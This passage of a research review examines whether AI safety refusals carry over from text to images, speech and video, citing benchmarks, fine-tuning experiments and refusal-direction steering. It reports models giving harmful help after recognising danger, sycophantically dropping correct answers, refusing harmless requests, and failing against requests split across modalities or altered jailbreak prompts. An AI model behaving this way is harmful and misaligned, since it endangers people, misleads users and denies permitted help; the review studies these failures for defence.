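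This experiment also differs from a text-only fix because each version trained on three modalities. A classifier trained on text, images and audio might classify video much better than one trained only on text.

### Why recognising harm is easier than refusing it

A classifier is instructed to judge every input, and that is its only task. A chatbot has to recognise the danger while responding to a request, then give that danger more weight than the request. It could correctly identify a pipe bomb in a photograph when asked and still explain how to build one. OmniGuard's results therefore suggest that a model can recognise similar harms in different modalities, but they don't show that refusal training in one modality will make it refuse in another.

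If a separate classifier flags a harmless photograph, the company can adjust the threshold or have a person review the case. A chatbot that refuses too much needs new instructions or more training, which may change its other behaviour. But the classifier protects people only where the company runs it, and someone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

The ability to recognize danger doesn't always carry over either, particularly when the danger comes from a combination of inputs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I want to fly" beside a picture of someone standing on a rooftop. Training on safety labels alone made Qwen2.5-Omni less accurate on tests that paired text with video or audio, although it had improved on each modality separately. Training on written explanations as well as labels improved its accuracy on both.

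### Harm that spreads from images to text

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied whether bad behaviour spreads in the same way. They fine-tuned Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,500 photographs of faces, each paired with a question and a racist answer. They then asked it 150 written questions and 250 questions about everyday photographs, all unrelated to the training. Another model scored each answer from 0 (acceptable) to 100 (severely harmful), and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

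The average score was 71 for questions with photographs and 41 for written ones. The original model had scored about 1 on the photograph questions. Harmful training in one narrow area had therefore affected ordinary conversation, even without images. The spread to text depended heavily on how many weights the researchers trained. With their smallest adapter, the score was 39 for photographs but only 1 for text, so testing that model with written questions alone would have missed the problem.

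The two sets of questions were different, so the gap in results may not come entirely from the images. Gulati and Raval report that making just 10 per cent of the training data harmful produced a score of 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. They give the same figures for the smallest adapter trained only on harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error and needs checking. Fine-tuning the model on good answers repaired it better than adjusting its internal activity while it ran, but neither method removed the harmful behaviour completely.

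Harmless training on images or audio could also weaken refusals that a model learned from text, but none of these experiments shows whether it does. Training on Yang and colleagues' neutral questions about threatening pictures made models safer against image attacks, but the researchers didn't retest the models on written attacks. Developers could check this fairly cheaply by giving a language model the same harmful written requests before and after each stage of training that adds images or audio. If the model refuses fewer of them, developers can train another copy on harmless text for the same number of steps. This would show whether the new modality caused the drop or whether any further training would have had the same effect.

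### What a convincing experiment would compare

To find out whether a text-only fix carries over, researchers would need several copies of the same model:

- **No further training.** This copy shows how often each attack succeeds before the fix, which is missing for Balaji and colleagues' 90 pictures.
- **Harmless text.** This training should be as long as the fix, to reveal any effect of extra training in general.
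- **Harmless images.** These would show whether the threatening content of Yang and colleagues' pictures mattered.
- **The fix in text.** Refusal training and unlearning would need separate copies, because they may carry over differently.
- **The same fix with images.** It should cover the same requests in the same number of examples, so that breadth doesn't get mixed up with modality.

Researchers would give every copy the same harmful requests as text and as images, along with harmless requests in both forms to measure over-refusal. Some tests should pair innocent text with a dangerous image, so that the model can't succeed by reading the text alone. The researchers would also need to have people check a sample of the replies, and to repeat the training several times because small differences between copies can arise by chance. Liu and colleagues' paired questions come closest to this design.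 Researchers could adapt them by replacing the facts about celebrities with harmful requests, and could record those requests to test speech.

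## Asking the same thing in text, image, speech and video

In a paired test, researchers give a model the same harmful request in several modalities and compare its answers. They only need to be able to prompt the model, so they can test commercial products as well as open models. But they usually test a finished model, without a copy from before its safety training. So if a model refuses 95 per cent of typed requests but only 60 per cent of the same requests spoken aloud, they can see that its safety is uneven but usually not why. A text-only fix may have failed to carry over to speech, or the developer may have trained on speech too and done it badly.

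### Converting, judging and scoring

Converting a request from text to another medium should change its form without changing its meaning. For speech, researchers usually feed the written request to a speech synthesiser. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,400 unsafe requests in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, which tested two open audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal. They used a single neutral voice, so accent and emotion couldn't account for the differences they found between typed and spoken requests. Images are harder because, although a picture of the typed words keeps the meaning exactly, a drawing of what the words describe may leave something out or add a clue.

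A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so another model usually judges them. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen-Plus, a commercial model, to judge whether the tested model had understood each request, whether its answer was harmful, and whether it had refused. Three people also judged 600 answers. Qwen-Plus agreed with each person on 99 to 100 per cent of refusal labels and 94 to 96 per cent of harm labels, but only 89 to 93 per cent of labels for understanding.

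The simplest score is the attack success rate in each modality. It can mislead badly when a model has trouble understanding one of them, as in this invented example:

| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200 | 200 |
| Requests the model understood | 200 | 80 |
| Harmful answers | 40 | 32 |
| Attack success rate, all requests | 20% | 16% |
| Attack success rate, understood requests | 20% | 40% |

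The model seems slightly safer with speech only because it misheard 120 of the requests and gave irrelevant replies. When it understood a spoken request, it was twice as likely to give a harmful answer.

One version of Omni-SafetyBench shows the request in a short video, with the words appearing one after another. Each of the six open models in the study understood fewer than 20 per cent of these videos, so Pan and colleagues gave them no score for that version.

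Counting only the requests that a model understood is an improvement, but it introduces two problems. First, the requests a model understands in speech may be the short, simple ones, so a fair comparison should use only those it understood in both forms. Pan and colleagues filtered each version separately. Second, they told the judge to treat any refusal on safety grounds as a sign of understanding. Suppose the model in the example had given a stock refusal to 60 of the recordings it misheard. The judge would count 140 requests as understood, and the attack success rate would drop from 40 to 23 per cent with the same number of harmful answers.

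### Omni-SafetyBench

Pan and colleagues took 972 harmful written requests from an older image test, MM-SafetyBench, and made 24 versions of each, for a total of 23,328 test items. Four versions put the whole request in a single modality: text, a picture of the words, a video of the words, or speech. In the other 20, typed text contains most of the request, but the harmful key phrase appears elsewhere. For example, the text might ask how to make the item in the picture, and the picture names or shows a weapon.

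| Where the key phrase appears | Versions |
|---|---|
| Image | Generated picture, typeset words, or both |
| Video | Generated video, typeset words, or both |
| Audio | Speech, or speech with added noise |
| Image and audio | Each of the 3 images with each of the 2 recordings |
| Video and audio | Each of the 3 videos with each of the 2 recordings |

In the versions that combine sound and vision, both carry the same phrase, so the model can work out the request from either one.

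For each version, let a be the attack success rate and r the refusal rate, both among understood requests. (The paper's printed formula for a counts safe answers, evidently a slip, since the text defines it as the chance of a harmful one.) The safety score is

(1 − a)(1 + 0.5r) / 1.5

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of the typed requests it understood and refused 58.6 per cent, for a score of 0.958 × 1.293 / 1.5 ≈ 0.83. The formula rewards outright refusal, so a model that never refused but always gave harmless advice would score only 0.67.

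Cross-modal safety consistency depends on the standard deviation, σ, of a model's safety scores across the versions:

consistency = e^(−5σ)

If a model scores 0.9 on half the versions and 0.5 on the other half, σ is 0.2 and its consistency is e^(−1), or about 0.37. A model that scores the same on every version has a consistency of 1.

Pan and colleagues tested ten models in 2025. These are the results for six of them:

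| Model | One modality | Text plus one other | Text, sound and vision | Average | Consistency | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
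| Unified-IO2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The paper gives Gemini's lowest score as 0.73, but the detailed results include a 0.71 for generated pictures. On those, Gemini gave few harmful answers but seldom refused outright. The lowest score for any model was 0.14, for MiniCPM-o 2.6 on images that combined a generated picture with typeset words. It gave harmful answers to 79 per cent of the requests it understood in that form.

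Consistency alone doesn't show that a model is safe. Unified-IO2 was almost as consistent as Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was unsafe in every modality. The benchmark also has no harmless requests, so it can't measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer.

### Whole requests and split requests

Pan and colleagues conclude that safety weakens as the combination of modalities becomes more complex, but their detailed results suggest a more specific pattern. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in the same 2025 tests, counting only requests the models understood.

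| Model | All typed | All in a picture of words | All spoken | Phrase in a picture of words, rest typed | Phrase spoken, rest typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, preview version | 8.7% | 2.9% | 8.1% | 27.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 24.3% | 19.6% |
| VITA-1.5 | 8.3% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 59.0% | 14.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 15.6% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 62.3% | 49.8% |

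Putting a complete request into a picture or a recording made little difference. Of the ten models, only three gave harmful answers more often to pictures of the words than to typed text, and only two did so for speech. The sharp increases came when the request was split between a harmless typed instruction and a harmful phrase placed elsewhere. Refusals therefore seem to have carried over reasonably well to harmful requests that weren't split, though counting every refusal as understanding may make these figures look better than they should.

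A split request differs from a typed one in two ways. Part of it is in another modality, and the model has to combine the parts. Omni-SafetyBench has no version that splits the request between two pieces of text, such as a typed instruction and a typed note it refers to. If models also failed on that version, the problem would be combining the parts rather than reading images or hearing speech.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether more safety training would help MiniCPM-o 2.6. They trained copies on two text-only datasets and two that paired images with text, then measured attack success again:

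| Training | All typed | Phrase in a picture of words | Phrase spoken | Phrase in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text: HH-Harmless | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Text: PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| Images and text: SPA-VL | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |
| Images and text: VLGuard | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Training on the better text dataset removed nearly two thirds of the harmful answers to typed requests, a little under half of those to requests with a spoken phrase, and about a third of those to requests with pictures. This partial transfer falls between the opposite conclusions that Chakraborty and colleagues and Yang and colleagues reached about whether text training protects against image attacks. Training on images with text did much better and also helped with speech, although neither dataset contained any audio.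 The datasets also cover different requests, which may explain some of this advantage.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Omni models to refuse the benchmark's own 972 requests, presented only as text. The safety score for the same requests when they combined text, sound and vision rose by only about 2 percentage points. The training was brief, so a longer run might have had more effect.

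A fix that required no training helped somewhat. When a detector flagged one of MiniCPM-o 2.6's answers as harmful, the system converted the image or audio into a written description and asked the model for a safer reply. The success rate of attacks using phrases in pictures fell from 62 to 33 per cent, which suggests that the model is already somewhat more cautious with written descriptions.

### Harm that neither part contains

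In Omni-SafetyBench, the picture or recording contains a phrase that is harmful by itself. Cases like Zhu and colleagues' rooftop example are harder, because neither the image nor the text is harmful alone. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested such combinations on a large scale in *VLSU*.

Apple researchers presented a benchmark at the ICLR conference that contains 8,187 real photographs paired with text. People rated the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material, such as a history lesson about a massacre, covers a harmful subject without promoting it and should get a helpful answer.

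The researchers asked models to sort each pair into the same three classes. When the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, models were right about 90 per cent of the time. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy was between 20 and 55 per cent across the five models they plotted, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random guessing would score 33 per cent. Calling a dangerous pair "borderline" also counted as an error, so the low figures include some cases where the model had detected a problem.

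Misreading the image explains only some of the failures. In 34 per cent of the errors on combined material, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly on their own. Asking models to examine the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8 to 54.4, but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On a simpler test with only two classes, the best models were GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, with an F1 of 74.6, compared with 91.0 for people.

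Most of this evidence measures classification, which is easier than refusing. Palaskar and colleagues tested refusals on only two older models. When told to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8 per cent of unsafe requests and 62.4 per cent of borderline ones. When told to be helpful, it refused 53.9 per cent of unsafe requests and 10.4 per cent of borderline ones. The instruction mainly moved the model's threshold for refusing. Its d′, a measure of how well it separated the two kinds of request, was 1.01 with the harmless instruction and 1.36 with the helpful one.

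### Comparing the combination with a written version

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a text-only control to this kind of test. It tests 16 models on 7,405 items that combine an image and text. The items cover safety, needless refusals, judging people by their appearance, and misleading text about an image. For the first three categories, Gemini rewrote each image and question as a single sentence with the same meaning, and GPT-5 Nano judged the answers to both versions.

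The researchers report the gap between versions for 13 models. The text scores below are calculated from those gaps.

| Model | Safe answers, text → image and text | Harmless requests answered, text → image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.5% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% → 54.9% | 98.0% → 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.6% → 43.0% | 83.8% → 80.3% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 50.0% → 36.2% | 93.1% → 90.0% |
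| MiniCPM 4.5 | 40.2% → 44.9% | 90.6% → 81.9% |

All of the 13 models except MiniCPM 4.5 were less safe with images, and the average drop across all 13 was about 7 points. But all 13 also refused more of the harmless requests when they came with an image. So most of the models became worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, rather than simply refusing less often.

Much of the problem was also present in text. Ovis2.5-9B handled only half of the dangerous requests safely when everything was written in one sentence, so even perfect transfer from text would leave it at half. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest commercial model in the study, scored 66.6 per cent on safety and 93.4 per cent on answering harmless requests when tested with images, but the paper gives no text scores for comparison.

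To write the control sentence, Gemini has to identify what is in the picture and connect it to the question, steps the tested model would otherwise have to do itself. Gemini may also make the danger more or less obvious. A gap could therefore mean that the tested model didn't see the danger, didn't connect the image with the text, or saw the danger and made the connection but answered anyway.

These failures need different fixes. Suppose someone photographs two bottles and asks how much of each to mix for a stronger cleaner, but the mixture would give off poisonous gas. If the model can't read the labels, or doesn't know that the products react, more refusal training won't help. If it explains the danger when asked directly but still gives quantities in reply to the original question, its refusals have failed to transfer. Testers can tell these failures apart by asking the model what is in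 the picture, then asking what could go wrong, then typing the whole question with the products named.

### Recognising the danger and helping anyway

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, ran a similar test on assistants in smart glasses. They paired short first-person videos with 2,902 harmful questions in synthetic speech, such as a request that would hurt someone visible in the video. Separately, they asked each model what the user wanted to do, whether that could cause harm, to whom and how. A judge model compared the replies with reference answers. On 225 replies that people also assessed, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.89.

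Models often identified the harm but still helped to cause it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave unsafe replies to 46 per cent of the questions, Gemma 4 E4B to 54 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to 87 per cent. These failures seem to come more from refusals not transferring than from models not understanding the harm. However, asking a model whether an action could cause harm prompts it to look for harm, which it may not have done when it first answered.

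The study also compared spoken and written replies to the same spoken questions. MiniCPM-o 2.6, which uses a separate speech module, had an unsafe rate of 67.8 per cent for speech and 67.4 per cent for text. Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which predicts audio tokens directly, had an unsafe rate of 72.9 per cent for speech and 66.2 per cent for text. The larger gap in Baichuan-Omni-1.5 would be expected if training on written answers had less influence on speech that the model generates itself, but a single model of this type is weak evidence.

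### Deliberate attacks

The requests in these benchmarks are mostly plain, but a determined attacker will also look for forms that the safety training didn't cover. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial and open models with 1,900 adversarial prompts. Some models that gave almost no harmful answers in text failed more than 75 per cent of the time on some categories when the researchers altered the images or audio. The highest failure rates were 89 per cent for images, with a Llama 4 model, and 75 per cent for audio, with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

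Those are the worst cases, and they come from specialised technical requests. For general harmful content, most of the altered recordings succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Unaltered synthetic speech almost never succeeded in most categories, but on the technical requests it succeeded 19 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 per cent against GPT-4o's audio version. Safety training may have covered these technical requests less thoroughly, in which case a small change of form is enough to get past it.

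Chen and colleagues predicted that close alignment between text and speech carries weaknesses from text into speech, and they tested this with attacks that already work in text. In experiments on recent omni-models in early 2026, text attacks converted into speech worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. The converted attacks remained effective when the attacker could use only audio.

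Chen and colleagues also estimated the difference, δ, between the models' internal representations of text and speech. For attacks that transferred, δ was small enough for their mathematical limit on the gap between the two success rates to apply. That is a weak requirement, because the limit applies whenever δ is below 2, and at a δ of 1 it still allows a gap of 71 percentage points. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory. The researchers don't claim that close alignment is the only reason attacks transfer.

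Altered recordings may succeed because they no longer resemble anything in a model's safety training. Aligning speech more closely with text should reduce that problem, but developers would then need to fix the weaknesses in text too.

### Sycophancy with images

Training on user approval can make a model flatter people in text, so it matters whether it also does so when the user asks about a picture or speaks aloud. Most tests ask a factual question and then have the user suggest a wrong answer. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three football players in a photograph, but both answered two when the prompt suggested that number.

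Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, asked models the same questions about images and written descriptions, and measured how often a user's opinion changed the answer. GPT-4o changed 12.4 per cent of its answers about images and 7.5 per cent of those about descriptions. InternVL2-76B, an open model, changed 13.1 and 0.1 per cent.

The descriptions were easier than the images, though, because Pi and colleagues made sure they contained the correct answer. A model that has just read "a boy wearing a blue shirt" has little reason to doubt it. When the researchers reduced the resolution of the images, models gave in more often, which suggests that uncertainty explains part of the gap. Deferring to someone who may have a better view is sensible, and a test needs to distinguish that from flattery. Training a model to resist wrong suggestions also made it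 reject correct ones. The researchers got a better balance by teaching the model to describe the image, then consider whether the user was right.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a newer model. When a false text accompanied an abnormal image, GPT-5.1 adopted the text's claim in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for Qwen3-Instruct. But GPT-5.1 described only 26 per cent of these images correctly without any text, so the false text often had no correct answer to displace. With the false text, its accuracy was 8 per cent. Adopting a false claim may also reflect reliance on documents rather than sycophancy. CSR-Bench found a similar weakness in Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 62 to 45 per cent when a question about an image included an invented general rule that pointed to the wrong answer.

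### Sycophancy with speech and video

Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Hearing is Believing?*. They asked mathematical and moral questions in text or speech, then had the user challenge the answer or suggest another, also in text or speech. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the model abandoned.

| Model | Both typed | Only the user's challenge spoken | Only the question spoken | Both spoken |
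|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini family | 3.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 23.9 |
| Average | 14.1 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 41.5 |

Putting one part in speech had a modest effect, but putting both in speech roughly tripled the average. The models also accepted valid corrections less often, fixing an average of 31 per cent of their wrong answers when both parts were typed and 23 per cent when both were spoken.

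This measure counts any change from a correct answer, so it includes cases where the model lost track of the spoken question. Yao and colleagues suggest this may contribute to the effect. In their main experiment, which used spoken questions and typed challenges, they also checked whether models switched to the user's suggested answer. In 14 of 18 comparisons, more than 60 per cent of the changed answers matched the user's suggestion. Random switching among the three wrong options would produce about 33 per cent, so much of the change was towards the user's view. Repeating the fully spoken test with a neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer again", would show how much of the remaining increase comes from forgetting.

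Background noise had no consistent effect on sycophancy, and slower speech reduced it slightly. Recordings of 100 of the mathematics questions by three human speakers led to the same conclusions as synthetic speech. Fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on 5,000 examples made it abandon fewer correct answers in every type of test.

For video, *Flattery in Motion* (2025) reports average sycophancy scores of 13.9 for GPT-4o mini and 44.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where lower is better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 15.3, so larger models may resist sycophancy better. These scores cover only video, so they don't show whether the same models are less sycophantic in text.

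The tests show that sycophancy occurs in every modality and is often worse outside text, but they don't show that user approval caused it. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of written conversations, leave another copy unchanged, and ask both about photographs and recordings. They would also need to test longer conversations, because *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes earlier research on sustained pressure over many turns as confined to text. A person who shares photographs of their paintings with a chatbot every week may want praise more than someone who asks it to count the football players in a picture.

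## Measurements inside the model

When a model gives a harmful answer about a photograph, it may have missed the danger, or it may have recognised the danger and helped anyway. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) tries to separate these cases by judging separately whether each reply shows any sign that the model recognised the harm and whether it refuses. Naming the danger and still helping is "informed compliance", and refusing without any sign of recognising the danger is "blind refusal". But a model can detect a danger without mentioning it. Researchers with the model's weights can look for such cases by recording its internal activity while it processes the request.

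### Refusal directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (Qwen3-VL-8B has 36). Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called a hidden state. Researchers often read the hidden state at the end of the input, when the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun its answer. To find a refusal direction, they take one layer and subtract one average from another:

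refusal direction = average hidden state for refused requests − average hidden state for answered requests

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Two refused requests produce (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two answered requests produce (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the refusal direction, (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same direction with a length of 1.

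A request's refusal score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. Refused requests score 7.8 on average, and answered ones score 2.8. If a request with a harmful picture produces (3, 2), it scores 3.4, so along this direction it is much closer to the average answered request.

### Finding a direction and testing it

A direction that separates refused requests from answered ones may not control refusal. If the refused requests were all about weapons and the answered ones about cooking, the direction might reflect only the topic. Researchers test this by changing the hidden state while the model runs, which they call steering. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) requires both that adding the direction produces refusals and that removing it suppresses them.

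In the example, adding (3, 4) to the harmful picture's hidden state gives (6, 6), which scores 8.4, more than the average refused request. To remove the direction, researchers subtract 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.96, −0.72) and a score of zero. They usually add the direction to harmless requests and remove it from harmful ones, as *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does, because adding it can't increase refusals if the model already refuses every request.

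Any large change to a hidden state might disrupt the model, so the test also needs a control, such as a random direction of the same length. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) adds a stricter control, a direction calculated after shuffling the labels that mark which requests the model refused.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a plain white picture in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B 100 harmless requests that sounded risky. The model refused 44 as text alone and 81 with the picture attached. The researchers then measured the average change that the picture had made to the hidden state and added it to the text-only requests. Refusals rose to 65, compared with 39 when they added a random direction. Subtracting the change from the requests with the picture lowered refusals to 64, compared with 79 for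 a random direction. The change in that one hidden state therefore caused about half of the picture's effect.

### The failed-transfer explanation

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that the training which connects a language model to an image encoder does not carry the model's text refusals over to pictures. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had another model caption each one. They gave vision-language models either the picture or the caption and told them to describe its harmful content. The table shows how often the models refused when the subject was guns.

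| Model | Original language model, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52% | 52% | 2% |
| InstructBLIP | 39% | 39% | 1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86% | 87% | 6% |

Image training left the text refusals almost unchanged, but they rarely carried over to pictures. The same was true of the other six subjects. However, some of these refusals weren't worth transferring. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 83 per cent of the captions about cigarettes, even though describing a photograph of a cigarette is harmless.

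To find out where refusals begin, the researchers converted each layer's hidden state into word probabilities and compared it with the layer before:

gain for a word at layer j = ln(probability at layer j ÷ probability at layer j − 1)

If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.01 to 0.20, it gains about 3.0 in natural log probability. The researchers identified the first layer at which a word like "sorry" gained more than any other word. Around that layer, the model also relied most on the harmful words in the caption, and refusals fell most when the researchers blocked it from using those words.

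At the same layers, the hidden states for a picture and its caption were much less alike than a separate model's comparison suggests. Xu and colleagues conclude that the layers that trigger refusal can't interpret the picture as they would the equivalent text. To test this, they added the caption's average hidden state to the picture's, and the models refused more often, especially when the change was made at those layers.

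This last test is weaker evidence than it appears. The caption's hidden state carries the caption's content, so adding it is a little like adding the caption to the prompt, which might help regardless of what had gone wrong with the image. Yang, Stice and colleagues' experiment better supports the same explanation, because narrowing the gap between image and text was enough to make models safer.

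Xu and colleagues' own fix, Text-Guided Alignment, works similarly. It trains the model on captioned pictures with a penalty when the hidden states for a picture differ from those for its caption, and uses a retrieved description of a similar picture as a guide. The resulting model refused 31 per cent of the gun pictures. LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model, refused 2 per cent, and a model trained with a version of Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning refused 21 per cent. The Text-Guided Alignment model did about as well as comparable models on ordinary vision tests.

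The improvement is large, but the underlying language model refused 52 per cent of the gun captions, and the repaired model still described more than 90 per cent of the bloody pictures. The retrieval collection also included 5,000 harmful texts, so retrieval for a harmful picture could return a written description of the harm. Retrieval can't explain the whole gain, because even without retrieval, the repaired model was safer than LLaVA-1.5, and giving LLaVA-1.5 the retrieved texts made little difference.

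### Seeing a gun and missing the danger

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B handle requests whose wording is harmless but whose picture makes them dangerous. In a pilot test, the model responded safely to 98.3 per cent of requests when the harmful cues were in the text and to 53.3 per cent when they were in the picture.

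The researchers read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures. In 37 per cent, the reply did not address the risky part of the picture. Shown a photograph of a woman pointing a gun at a man, for example, the model offered general tips on communicating under pressure. In the other 63 per cent, the model responded to the risky content but raised no safety concern. When a user asked about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", it pointed out that the item was a pistol and then gave advice on swapping the parts. These figures are based on replies, so in some of the 37 per cent the model may have detected the risky content without mentioning it.

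The internal measurements help explain both kinds of failure. Xiao and colleagues paired each of 300 pictures with two versions of a question, one in explicitly harmful words and one in innocent words. The two versions produced hidden states close together on an axis representing meaning but far apart on the refusal axis, because the harmful words triggered activity that the picture alone did not.

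They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from other tokens. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16 per cent of the attention to text, while harmful parts of images received 3 per cent of the attention to images. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because an image can produce hundreds of tokens, and only a few of them may show the harmful part.

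To test whether the text signal could be reused, the researchers calculated a direction from harmful written requests that the model refused and risky image-text requests that it answered. They added this direction to the risky requests and measured the log-odds of a refusal, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the answer would begin with a refusal. On this scale, a rise in p from 0.1 to 0.5 is an increase of 2.2.

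Adding the direction substantially raised the score at many layers, generally for ordinary questions about pictures as well as for risky requests. At a few layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, it raised the score much more for risky requests than for ordinary questions. These layers come just before the ones most involved in refusal. Xiao and colleagues infer that adding the direction there makes the model more sensitive to danger instead of simply making it refuse.

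They then refined that direction with a short training run that did not change the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies before and after they added the refined direction.

| Type of request | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and text harmless separately, dangerous together | 46.7 → 19.8 | 68.9 → 23.4 |
| Harmful instruction written in a picture | 28.6 → 8.2 | 31.8 → 1.0 |
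| Harmful picture, innocent text | 92.5 → 64.5 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
| Harmful picture, harmful text | 27.1 → 5.9 | 41.3 → 12.6 |

In the last two rows, any reply without a recognisable refusal counts as unsafe, so the figures probably overstate the harm. On the requests in the first row, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38 to 70 per cent, so the model wasn't just refusing more.

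The evidence that steering preserved the models' ordinary abilities is a little weaker than the paper suggests. All 217 harmless examples used to refine the direction came from MM-Vet, one of the paper's three tests of those abilities. Scores on the other two hardly changed for these models, but none of the three tests is designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that look risky.

### A text direction that also catches harmless pictures

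D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, calculated refusal directions from written requests alone. Their first method amplified whatever amount of the direction a picture had already produced:

new hidden state = h + α × (h · d) × d

Here h is the original hidden state, d is the refusal direction with a length of 1, h · d is the refusal score and α sets the strength of the adjustment. When α is 1, the score doubles. The researchers asked three models to caption harmful and harmless pictures. At most layers, the adjustment made the models refuse harmful pictures more often, but at some layers it also made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 3 refused 96.4 per cent of the harmless pictures when the adjustment was applied at layer 10.

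The two-number example shows how this can happen. Doubling the scores raises the harmful picture from 3.4 to 6.8, but it also raises a harmless picture from 2.8 to 5.6, and both are then closer to the refused requests than to the answered ones. D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures of every kind already had hidden states pointing towards refusal, apparently because they were pictures.

They measured this common component with randomly coloured images and subtracted it first. If such images score 3.0 on average, the harmful picture now scores 0.4 and the harmless one −0.2. The complete method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering, leaves inputs with negative scores alone and pushes those with positive scores towards refusal. It also chooses the layer automatically, using written examples and the coloured images. The table gives refusal rates before and after steering, in per cent.

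| Model | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures | Harmful videos with innocent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 26.2 → 78.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 28.8 → 69.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | Not tested |

This is the clearest evidence that something learned from text can separate harmful pictures from harmless ones. The method uses the model's activations to decide whether to intervene, so Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states must already have distinguished most of the harmful pictures, even though the unmodified model refused only 14 per cent of them.

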